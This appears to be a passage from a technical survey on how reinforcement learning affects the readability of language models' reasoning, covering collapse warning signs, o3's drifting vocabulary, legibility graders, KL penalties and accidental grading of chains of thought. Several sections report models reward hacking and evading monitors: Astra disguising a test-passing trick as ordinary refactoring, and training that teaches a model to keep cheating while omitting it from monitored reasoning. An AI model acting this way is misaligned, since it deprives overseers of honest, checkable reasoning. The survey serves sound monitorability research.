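Batch averages can hide the start of a collapse. In the PURE run, for example, wrong answers had been long and repetitive for hundreds of steps, so the useful sign was a change among the correct answers alone.

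KL divergence can also fail to show the start of the decline. In the VeXact comparison, the researchers measured how far each update moved the policy from the version that generated the responses, rather than from a reference model. When the training engine recomputed the earlier probabilities, this divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

The timings below mostly come from one run or a small group of runs, so they are examples rather than rules.

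| Warning sign | What it measures | What it can catch | How early it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd openings | Share of responses without the model's usual first words | Drift in a model with a very regular opening | About 15 steps before junk in Kevin |
| Correct answers at the token limit | Share of correct answers that run out of space | Loops that earn a reward | 4 steps before PURE collapsed |
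| Repetition in correct answers | Long identical passages | Exact repetition, but not near-synonyms | 4 steps before PURE collapsed |
| Largest mismatch for a single token | Biggest difference between the two engines' probabilities | Numerical faults that an average hides | Rose with entropy before the reward fell in *LongCat-Next* |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability | Gibberish if it rises sharply, possible loops if it falls | Rose before the reward fell in *LongCat-Next* |
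| Gradient norm | Size of each update before clipping | Sudden, extreme updates | Spiked only after the reward had started falling in the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities |
| KL divergence from the previous policy | How far an update moves the model | Large changes in the policy | Missed the first 700 steps of trouble in the same run |
| Reward and test scores | Success on the task | Damage from any cause, once it affects results | Hundreds of steps before the final collapse in the same run, but no warning in PURE |

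## How readable does the reasoning stay?

The reasoning is still easy to read in most models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented exception. Some of its reasoning looks obviously strange, but it also uses ordinary words with new meanings.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

In OpenAI's March 2026 study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints of o3 from a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five tests set in invented situations, such as logging measurements that break a required limit. For each use, they asked whether the word referred to something inside the situation or to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside.

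Early in training, the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the situation.

Suppose a model is working on a task about a football league. "Check the scoreboard" would normally mean looking up the results, but late in training the model might use it to mean guessing how a hidden program will grade its answer. The phrase is short and grammatical, so a reader could easily assume the usual meaning.

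Word frequencies can identify unusual vocabulary in the model's reasoning, but they can't show what those words refer to. The researchers compared how often words occur in the reasoning and in general web text, and found that words like "disclaim" and "overshadows" are far more common in the reasoning.

The meaning of a name can broaden in the same way. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "Redwood" in reasoning about almost anything to do with safety or testing. In the five tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

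The rise in frequency is weaker evidence of drift than the change in what the words refer to. A model that writes more about monitoring will use words for it more often, even if its language stays the same. The tests also deal with honesty and cooperation, where monitoring is a natural subject, so they don't show how much o3's vocabulary changed on other tasks, such as maths problems.

### The repeated strings came later

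o3's best-known oddities are repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen has since reported that these grew mainly during the later safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model to imitate selected reasoning text. Before that stage, the reasoning wasn't ordinary English either, but it contained much less of this repetition. The finding surprised Schoen, who based it on examples from before and after the safety training, so it is unclear exactly how much each stage contributed.

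If Schoen is right, the most famous example of strange reasoning is weak evidence of what long reinforcement learning does by itself, and training a model directly on chosen reasoning text can make its reasoning harder to read.

### How a legibility grader works

Nobody can read millions of responses, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for a grader built at Google DeepMind. The grader gives two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility and one for coverage. Legibility is how well the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the answer.

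A response can do well on legibility and badly on coverage, or the reverse. One example in the prompt is an English question about the longest side of a right triangle. A complete solution in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A solution consisting only of "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it leaves out where the 25 came from.

The researchers tested the grader by damaging good reasoning in known ways. When they encoded it, rewrote it in an invented language, inserted nonsense words or switched languages every few words, the legibility score fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. When they removed steps instead, the coverage score fell, but legibility often stayed high.

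They then graded reasoning from five models on hard science, maths and puzzle questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main grader, and they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (Pro as grader) | Legibility (Flash as grader) | Coverage (Pro as grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
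| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

No response scored below 2 for legibility. When the grader took off points, it was usually for circular or convoluted reasoning. R1 also occasionally switched to Chinese.

Both graders ranked the models in the same order for legibility, but Qwen3 fell 6.4 points short of a perfect score when Flash graded it and 2.7 points short with the other grader. A difference of a few points between two versions of a model would therefore mean little unless the same grader scored both.

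### What can the grader miss?

These high scores cover only correct answers. Emmons and colleagues left out wrong ones because a hard question can confuse a model, and they wanted to measure readability rather than ability. That suits their purpose, but it excludes any reasoning that becomes unreadable and ends in a wrong answer.

The language rule can also give misleading results. The grader compares the reasoning's language with the prompt's, so clear English reasoning about a Chinese question scores 0. The Llama model that switched from Ukrainian to English would score close to zero, although most researchers could read its English reasoning more easily. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language.

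A more serious problem is that Emmons and colleagues tested the grader on damage they had made themselves, such as encoded text and invented languages, which are easy to recognise. A sentence like "the watchers may check this" would probably get full marks, even if the model had given "watchers" a special meaning. The researchers acknowledge that a model's reasoning may become unreadable in ways they did not test, so the scores could be too high.

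The coverage score also depends on the grader's ability. A strong model can fill in missing steps without detecting that they are missing, and may then give a full coverage score to reasoning that a person couldn't follow.

### The same model on two hosting services

The software that runs a model can also make its reasoning look worse than it is. An earlier test found that R1's reasoning was often illegible, with strings such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but a different hosting service (a company that runs open models for other people).

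In both runs, the model answered 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond set three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both services stored the model's weights with the same 8-bit rounding.

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (new run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
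| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With about 300 answers from each service, the 4-point difference in correct answers could easily be chance. Targon's rate of incorrect answers was 11.5 points higher than Novita's, which is harder to explain by chance. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least readable, with an average score of at least 7, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing questions by how unreadable Targon's reasoning was probably exaggerates this difference.

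DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with and used accuracy to judge whether Novita or Targon was more likely to be running the model properly. The results favored Novita, so most of the gibberish probably came from the way Targon ran R1. Such gibberish isn't drift, because training didn't cause it. In that respect it resembles the training-inference mismatch.

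Of the 60 Targon responses in the comparison that scored at least 7 for illegibility, 42 were incorrect. The method of Emmons and colleagues ignores wrong answers, so it would have left out all 42.

The original test's author accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results, and also said that the grader had given some high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. The new run contains similar cases. Only three of its responses scored as high as 5 for illegibility, and GPT-4o gave one of them that score partly because its chemical notation might confuse some readers, though a chemist might have had no trouble with it.

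Unreadable text might still help a model, even if clear reasoning would help it more. The original test's author raised this possibility, and nostalgebraist agreed that the new run hadn't tested it. A direct test would stop the model when its reasoning becomes unreadable, ask for an answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives when allowed to continue.

### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

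Readability can also be measured by what a reader can do with the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a weaker model part of a strong model's reasoning and checked whether the weaker model could finish the problem.

They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer and cut it off at different points. The weaker model could write up to 1,024 tokens more before answering. The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy across all the cuts:

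transfer utility = (1/50) · Σ accuracy(x), for x = 2%, 4%, …, 100%

Here accuracy(x) is the share of problems the weaker model solves after seeing the first x% of the steps. An invented example with only five cuts shows what the score measures.

| Share of the reasoning shown | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
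| Average | 62% | 40% |

The weaker model does equally well when given all of Model A's reasoning or all of Model B's. But each part of Model A's reasoning helps the weaker model, while Model B's helps little until the end.

A model could get a high score by stating the answer in its first sentence. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly the weaker model's first successes are spread through the reasoning. They also recalculated the main score using only the cuts that came before the correct answer appeared. The rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, so early answers don't explain most of the result.

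The researchers tested 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions, using two small models as the weaker readers. In a separate test, a small model judged whether a piece of reasoning was right or wrong. The last two columns below give its F1 score on maths. The score is 1 if the model flags every wrong solution and no right ones. Some errors were the models' own, while others came from a larger model that had inserted a mistake and carried it through to the answer.

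| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Transfer rank (of 12) | F1 on inserted errors | F1 on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility with the grader from Emmons and colleagues, slightly higher than R1. But its reasoning was among the least useful to weaker models, and a small monitor often misjudged it when the errors were natural. Each sentence can be clear even when the text leaves out steps that a strong reader doesn't need.

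Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility across all their results. Their data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the most accurate models rank lowest for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits that conclusion, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which are also among the four most accurate models, ranked first and third for transfer utility.

Length matters more, since models that wrote longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). The growth in response length during training may therefore sometimes make reasoning easier to use, even though it takes longer to read. The ranking stayed fairly similar after adjusting for length.

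Higher transfer utility was associated with more reliable monitoring on maths, but on the graduate-level science questions the link disappeared after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models can check a line of algebra but don't know enough chemistry or physics to check a factual claim. These correlations come from only a dozen models. No people took part, so the measure may not reflect what a human reader would find clear.

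They also compared transfer utility with the scores of two reward models trained on people's preferences. When they looked only at problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Optimising for reward models like these would therefore do little to keep a model's reasoning useful to a weaker reader.

### Shorthand that didn't save tokens

Some reasoning becomes terse rather than strange. 1a3orn studied this in DeepSeek V3.2, a later model than R1, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began each puzzle in fairly complete sentences. Later in the same response, it dropped verbs such as "is" and "are", left out spaces after commas and shortened the animal names.

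Many of the model's abbreviations were no more efficient than the full words. DeepSeek's developers used a length penalty when they trained V3.2, but the penalty applies to tokens rather than letters. "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, "Fish" takes one and "Fs" takes two, and "Cat" and "Ct" take one each. Common words often have their own token, while a rare abbreviation may need several.

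In one passage, the shorthand took 92 tokens. When 1a3orn spelled out the shortened words and left everything else alone, it took 89.

1a3orn argues that the model is imitating how people write when they work quickly. People shorten words to save typing, and a model trained on their notes can copy the habit without getting the benefit. Some of the Chinese in models' reasoning also supports this explanation. One model wrote 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("don't know either") would make sense. The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so people who type Chinese by its pronunciation can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type by pronunciation, so it most likely learned the mistake from human text.

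This is good evidence against an efficient new code, at least for the abbreviated names. It is weaker evidence about the terse style as a whole, because both versions in 1a3orn's comparison omitted the same verbs, and leaving out "is" usually saves a token. The length penalty may therefore have encouraged a note-taking style that the model already knew, including some habits that saved no tokens.

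Text written by humans isn't always easy to follow. Most people's private notes use ordinary words and abbreviations, but they can be hard for anyone else to understand.

### What do system cards show about more recent models?

Developers rarely publish the full reasoning of their commercial models, so much of the recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports they release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a loss of information in the model's reasoning more than a change of language. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor model read only Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer.

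The monitor did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, most of the difference disappeared in three of the tests.

It remained in two others. On one set of health questions, a change OpenAI made to the task affected Astra's answers. In its reasoning, Astra justified each answer with a plausible argument that seemed unrelated to the change.

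Wording also caused some of the trouble. In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a trick for passing the tests as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to describe it as a way around the rules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording in these cases "less legible", but it is normal English, so a grader that looks for gibberish would probably find nothing wrong with it.

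In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of its earlier models. It also reported that the model doesn't always put its reasoning about being graded into words, so even readable text can leave out something important.

These cases and the foreign words that OpenAI reported in GPT-5.3-Codex suggest that newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily easier to read. But the companies are comparing finished models, which differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the system cards can't show what caused the changes.

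### Do word meanings drift by default?

Schoen argues that training with outcome rewards will change what words mean in a model's reasoning unless developers prevent it. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn see o3 as an outlier and think readability depends mostly on the data a model starts from and the details of its training.

The two sides agree on several points. Neither side thinks that models are inventing a whole new language or that strong reasoning has to be unreadable. Both regard most of the repeated strings in o3's reasoning as useless. Schoen thinks easy remedies probably exist, but doubts that developers will apply them carefully.

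Schoen's best evidence is the change in o3's vocabulary before safety training. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero also fits, as does *CWM*'s report that successful attempts can reinforce gibberish. Earlier experiments with pairs of networks make the idea more plausible, since the networks' language drifted whenever the reward covered only the task.

nostalgebraist replies that no other company's models seem to write anything as strange as o3 does. Models from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers produce much more ordinary reasoning, and some of them are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is an especially useful case because its developers did so little to control its reasoning. nostalgebraist recalls it as much easier to read than o3, even though it mixed languages.

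1a3orn adds that OpenAI's later models may not be independent evidence. If OpenAI trained them on reasoning from o3, they could have inherited its vocabulary without any new drift. 1a3orn also considers "watchers" fairly ordinary jargon, of the kind people invent all the time. Schoen strongly disagrees, because what the terms referred to changed during training, which is more than a slight narrowing of meaning.

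The two views roughly predict the following.

| Experiment | If meanings drift by default | If starting data and setup matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Train several families of models with outcome rewards and nothing to protect the wording | Meanings change in most of them | Meanings change in some and barely change in others |
| Train copies of one model that start from different reasoning examples | All the copies drift eventually | Copies that start from clear reasoning stay much clearer |
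| Fix faults in the training setup without training on the reasoning text | Drift continues | Much of the strange text disappears |

Existing models don't provide enough evidence to settle this, because companies seldom disclose how they trained the reasoning text. If a model's reasoning is clear, its developers may have started from good examples, or they may have rewarded clear reasoning during training. nostalgebraist points out that if hidden remedies can explain every readable model, no finished model could be evidence against Schoen's view. The opposing view has a similar weakness, since its supporters can blame any unreadable model on a hidden training fault.

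The Claude models' clear reasoning once looked like evidence that a good start is enough to keep reasoning readable. It later emerged that Anthropic had accidentally let the program that computed rewards see the reasoning during part of the training of several recent versions. Schoen concludes that these models aren't evidence of what happens without pressure on the reasoning text. nostalgebraist doubts that the accident explains their clarity, because the program had no instructions about how to treat the reasoning. Training on o3's reasoning text seems to have made it less readable, which supports this doubt.

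The disagreement matters most when the reasoning of a company's models suddenly becomes easier to read. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would find it plausible that the company had fixed a problem in its training. Schoen would suspect that the company had trained the reasoning to look good, which could also teach a model to leave out anything a reader might object to.

Researchers could test this by training several copies of an open model with the same outcome reward. Some copies would start from clear worked solutions and others from terse notes, with no further pressure on the reasoning text. As well as using a legibility grader, the researchers would have to check whether common words still meant the same thing at the end of training as at the start.

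## Does holding the model close to its starting text prevent drift?

Holding a model close to its starting text can slow drift and sometimes prevent collapse, but the KL penalties used in long reasoning runs are usually too weak to keep the model's wording from changing. R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty throughout and still began to mix English and Chinese.

### How large is the penalty?

When the KL formula uses natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats. Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token answer and departs from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token, or 100 nats in total. With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, summing the penalty over the whole answer gives 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, while averaging it over the tokens gives 0.00002.

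The original GRPO formula also divides the effect of the reward by length, so comparing the two at a single token is fairer. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that a summed penalty counts each token's own divergence and that of every later token, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own. In the example, the first token's penalty is 0.1 with the summed version and about 0.00002 with the token-level one, while its advantage might be 1. Zhang and Ba found that the summed penalty did not help with long reasoning, and they recommend the token-level one.

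The penalty is weak even for a token that has changed a lot, such as "Amigos" in the earlier example, whose probability went from 0.01 to 0.30. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a formula for how strongly GRPO's penalty acts on a token that the model has written:

push = β × (reference probability / policy probability − 1)

With β at 0.001, the push on "Amigos" is about −0.00097, and it could not go beyond −0.001 even if the word became almost certain. One correct answer with an advantage of 1 would push the word up about a thousand times as hard.

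By a rough estimate, the penalty couldn't reliably keep out even a useless word with no connection to success. The penalty pushes weakly but in a constant direction, so it could outweigh the reward's effects if they cancelled out over enough questions. R1-Zero trained on only 12,800 questions before its developers changed the reference model. If half of all responses contained the word, luck alone would typically give it an average advantage of about 0.002, positive or negative, over that many questions, which is roughly twice the largest push the penalty can give.

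Some implementations don't hold the model close to the reference. The simplest estimate of the divergence at a token is ln(policy probability) − ln(reference probability). If a programmer puts this directly into the training objective, the reference term drops out of the update, because changing the policy's weights doesn't change the reference. The remaining term lowers the probability of whatever the model wrote, and these changes cancel on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) tested this version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the same reward, the model moved further from the reference than with correct versions, whatever the coefficient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows more generally that adding an estimate to the reward produces different updates from adding the same estimate to the training objective.

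### Mixed results from real runs

The best case for the penalty comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Without the penalty, training failed catastrophically and the training-inference mismatch grew without limit. With it, all training metrics stayed stable.

The penalty helped much less in other runs. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) used GRPO on the Countdown puzzle with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and the reward still fell to zero around step 900. The researchers think the penalty limits the average departure from the reference but not the occasional sample that causes an extreme update. They tried only one coefficient, and a stronger penalty did stabilise a related method. In the Kevin run, the penalty slowed learning without making it more stable. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment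 for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on agents' success rates during training.

The results may differ because the runs were unstable for different reasons. These comparisons also measured rewards, success rates and numerical stability rather than the text, so a model could do well on all three while its vocabulary changed.

### What happens when the reference moves?

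DeepSeek's developers replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divided the training into 26 stretches. The penalty for diverging from the reference limited how far the model moved within each stretch, but not how far it moved from the starting model overall.

Small changes can compound quickly this way. If a word could only double in frequency during each stretch, it would be about a million times as common after 20 stretches. A word that began as one token in ten million could then make up one token in ten.

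*DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps growing as the model improves, even if the changes are useful.

Replacing the reference is closely related to weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its best possible policy, i rounds give the same result as training against the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. For R1-Zero's 26 stretches, the equivalent coefficient against the starting model would be about 0.00004. Real training doesn't reach the best policy in each round, so this is only a guide. In the researchers' experiments with a learned reward model, replacing the reference worked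 better than shrinking the coefficient, and both worked better than a fixed penalty. They think a recent reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate.

NVIDIA's ProRL approach used resets in a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight successive training runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. Towards the end of the first, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. NVIDIA then did a reset, making the current policy the new reference and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates, and the scores began to rise again.

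By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on maths, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the developers also added data, changed the reward and sampled more responses per question. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags.

The resets did not prevent repetition. In the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The developers then penalised responses that did not end properly, and length fell modestly. The KL penalty was active throughout, but in this case it did not prevent the increase in length that the more specific penalty partly reversed.

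Zhang and Ba move the reference a little after every update instead of in jumps:

new reference weights = η × old reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

If η is 0.99, the reference trails the policy by roughly 100 updates. The penalty then mainly limits how fast the model changes, and is very small for slow drift. Combining this moving reference with a more precise divergence calculation raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% with ordinary GRPO to 53.9%. Zhang and Ba did not test whether the reasoning stayed readable.

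### Limiting each update

Developers can also limit how far each update moves the policy from the version that wrote the responses. GRPO does this by clipping, but its usual form sets no upper limit on how hard an update pushes down a token in a wrong answer if that token has become more probable since the model wrote it. If the token has become ten times as probable, the update pushes it down ten times as hard.

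In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text on maths problems in several ways, all without a penalty for moving away from the original reference model. Standard GRPO collapsed partway through training. It stayed stable when the researchers capped the multiplier for wrong answers at 3 or added a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

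They then tested a simpler method that leaves out the multiplier. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, scaled so that the starting model scores 1.00.

| Clipping | Penalty for leaving the previous policy | Penalty for leaving the original reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.86 |
| Yes | No | No | 1.11 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.11 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.05 |

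Clipping accounted for almost all of the difference, although it affected only about 1% of the probability ratios. Without clipping, the simpler method stayed numerically stable and avoided the sudden collapse, but its responses shrank to almost nothing. The model sometimes wrote little more than the tag that opens its reasoning, which still earned some reward for formatting.

Liu, Meng and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the original reference limits the model's performance. Nearly all of the difference between those rows comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where the model scored 28.3 without the reference penalty and 21.0 with it. The model did slightly better with the penalty on two of the other five benchmarks, so this is fairly weak evidence that the penalty lowers performance in general.

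Other teams have dropped the penalty for similar reasons. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that KL divergence rises faster in models that handle images than in text-only ones, and that suppressing the rise noticeably limited what the model could do. NVIDIA's developers reply that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models fresh from pretraining, which have to change a lot, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from staying close to its starting point. *Ring-Zero* doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its run also started from a model without prior training on worked reasoning, yet failed without the penalty.

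Excluding improbable tokens during training, another possible way to keep text ordinary, did not work for the GLM developers. They excluded the least probable tokens, which together make up a small share of the probability, such as 10%, and garbled text became more likely later in the run. It disappeared when they allowed every token. They suspect that a model never learns to avoid rare tokens if it never writes them. NVIDIA also found a high sampling temperature more stable than a low one. In the last stage of training R1, however, DeepSeek's developers lowered the temperature to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

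### Starting from readable reasoning

Supervised training on written examples affects wording more directly than a KL penalty does. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains that a model can't imitate human-like reasoning well while moving arbitrarily far from human language, because every token counts toward the training loss.

When DeepSeek's developers built R1, they trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before starting reinforcement learning, then alternated the two kinds of training. To make the examples, they sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

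| Stage | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| After the readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| After more supervised training | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| After more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

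R1 caught up with R1-Zero in maths but not in science. Readable examples may have limited its reasoning there, but the two models were also trained differently in many other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure how much readability reduced performance.

R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. *DeepSeek-R1* says this conversational style mainly reflects the developers' choices and could lead people to trust the model more than they should.

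The GLM developers found that reinforcement learning became severely unstable and could collapse when the examples used to train the model beforehand contained a lot of meaningless reasoning. Reinforcement learning still worked when the examples had inconsistent formatting or some repetition, though clean examples gave more stable training and better final results. Doubling the training on examples from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised the score by about two points, but the difference had almost vanished after reinforcement learning.

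The GLM developers also added good solutions from later checkpoints to the starting examples and trained again. Each round gives them a chance to remove strange text before the model learns from it. However, a filter for repetition and foreign words would miss an ordinary word used with a new meaning, and the next model would learn that meaning as normal. Supervised training can also make the wording worse, as the later safety training of o3 apparently did.

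### Should developers reward readable reasoning?

DeepSeek's language consistency reward already grades one aspect of the reasoning. The GLM developers went slightly further and gave a low reward to reasoning that mixed Chinese and English extensively or contained large blocks of repetition. Such rules grade the form of the text and don't measure whether a reader can follow the argument.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded solutions that a weaker model could check. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They repeated this in rounds, so the verifier kept learning from new wrong solutions meant to pass as correct.

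As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a small model therefore made correct solutions easier for people to check, but it also made mistakes more convincing.

The helpful prover improved during training but ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss by using two models. The first learns only to solve problems, and the second rewrites its solutions to be easy to check while keeping the answer. This should help a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right. It is less useful for finding out how the first model reached the answer, because that model's original reasoning can keep drifting.

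Grading the reasoning can also make it less informative. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if a monitor finds that its reasoning mentions cheating. Failing honestly earns 0, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training may then teach the model to keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries to reverse this by rewarding disclosure. The researchers add something to a prompt that might sway the model towards a particular answer. The model scores 4 if it gives that answer and its reasoning cites the addition as a reason, −2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. Once the model has followed the addition, it scores higher by disclosing this than by staying silent. But following the addition and disclosing it also scores higher than ignoring it, so the reward could teach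 the model to be swayed more often. The monitor can check whether the reasoning cites the addition, but not whether the addition caused the answer.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. These graders were language models whose scores affected the reward. OpenAI found the problem with a new system that scans training runs for this mistake, and concluded that the grading had probably done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees.

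OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well a monitor could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference on that measure.

Redwood's main reservation is that these tests could miss a change in a rare behavior. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. If one in a thousand of those mentioned a worrying goal and the grader marked them down, only 15 responses in a million would be penalized. That is too few to affect an average, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The review gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed a behavior like this.

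OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. In nearly all of them, the grading affected more responses than it had in any of the released models. These experiments are good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but Redwood points out that a model might learn to hide a rare admission faster or slower than it changes those properties.

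Anthropic's accidental grading was on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

Keeping the reasoning away from graders doesn't remove all pressure on it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits learned for one can spread to the other. Redwood thinks this spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A KL penalty could have a similar effect. If the starting model seldom writes about cheating, it gives a low probability to a sentence that admits to cheating,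 so the penalty slightly favours leaving that sentence out.

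## When does the reward itself pay for strange text?

A reward favors strange text when an answer scores higher in a strange form than in a plain form with the same content. If both forms score the same, the drift has some other cause.

To test this, take an answer, change only the odd feature and score both versions. The numbers below are invented.

| Reward | Odd feature | Plain version | Odd version | Difference |
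|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | One Chinese word in 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answer checker plus DeepSeek's language reward | One Chinese word in 100 | 2.00 | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| Learned reward model | Bold phrases throughout | 2.10 | 2.60 | +0.50 |

The Chinese word doesn't affect the checker's score but lowers the language reward, while the bold formatting raises the reward model's score. One pair is weak evidence, so a real test would average over a few hundred answers.

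The effect of the extra 0.50 on training depends on how much scores vary for other reasons. Suppose half the responses in a group use bold, and differences in content alone give scores a standard deviation of 1. GRPO then gives the bold responses an average advantage of about +0.24 and the plain ones −0.24. After 100 groups of eight, chance typically shifts these averages by about 0.04, so bold would spread quickly. If the responses are otherwise equally good, even a tiny reward can have a strong effect, as with DeepSeek's language reward.

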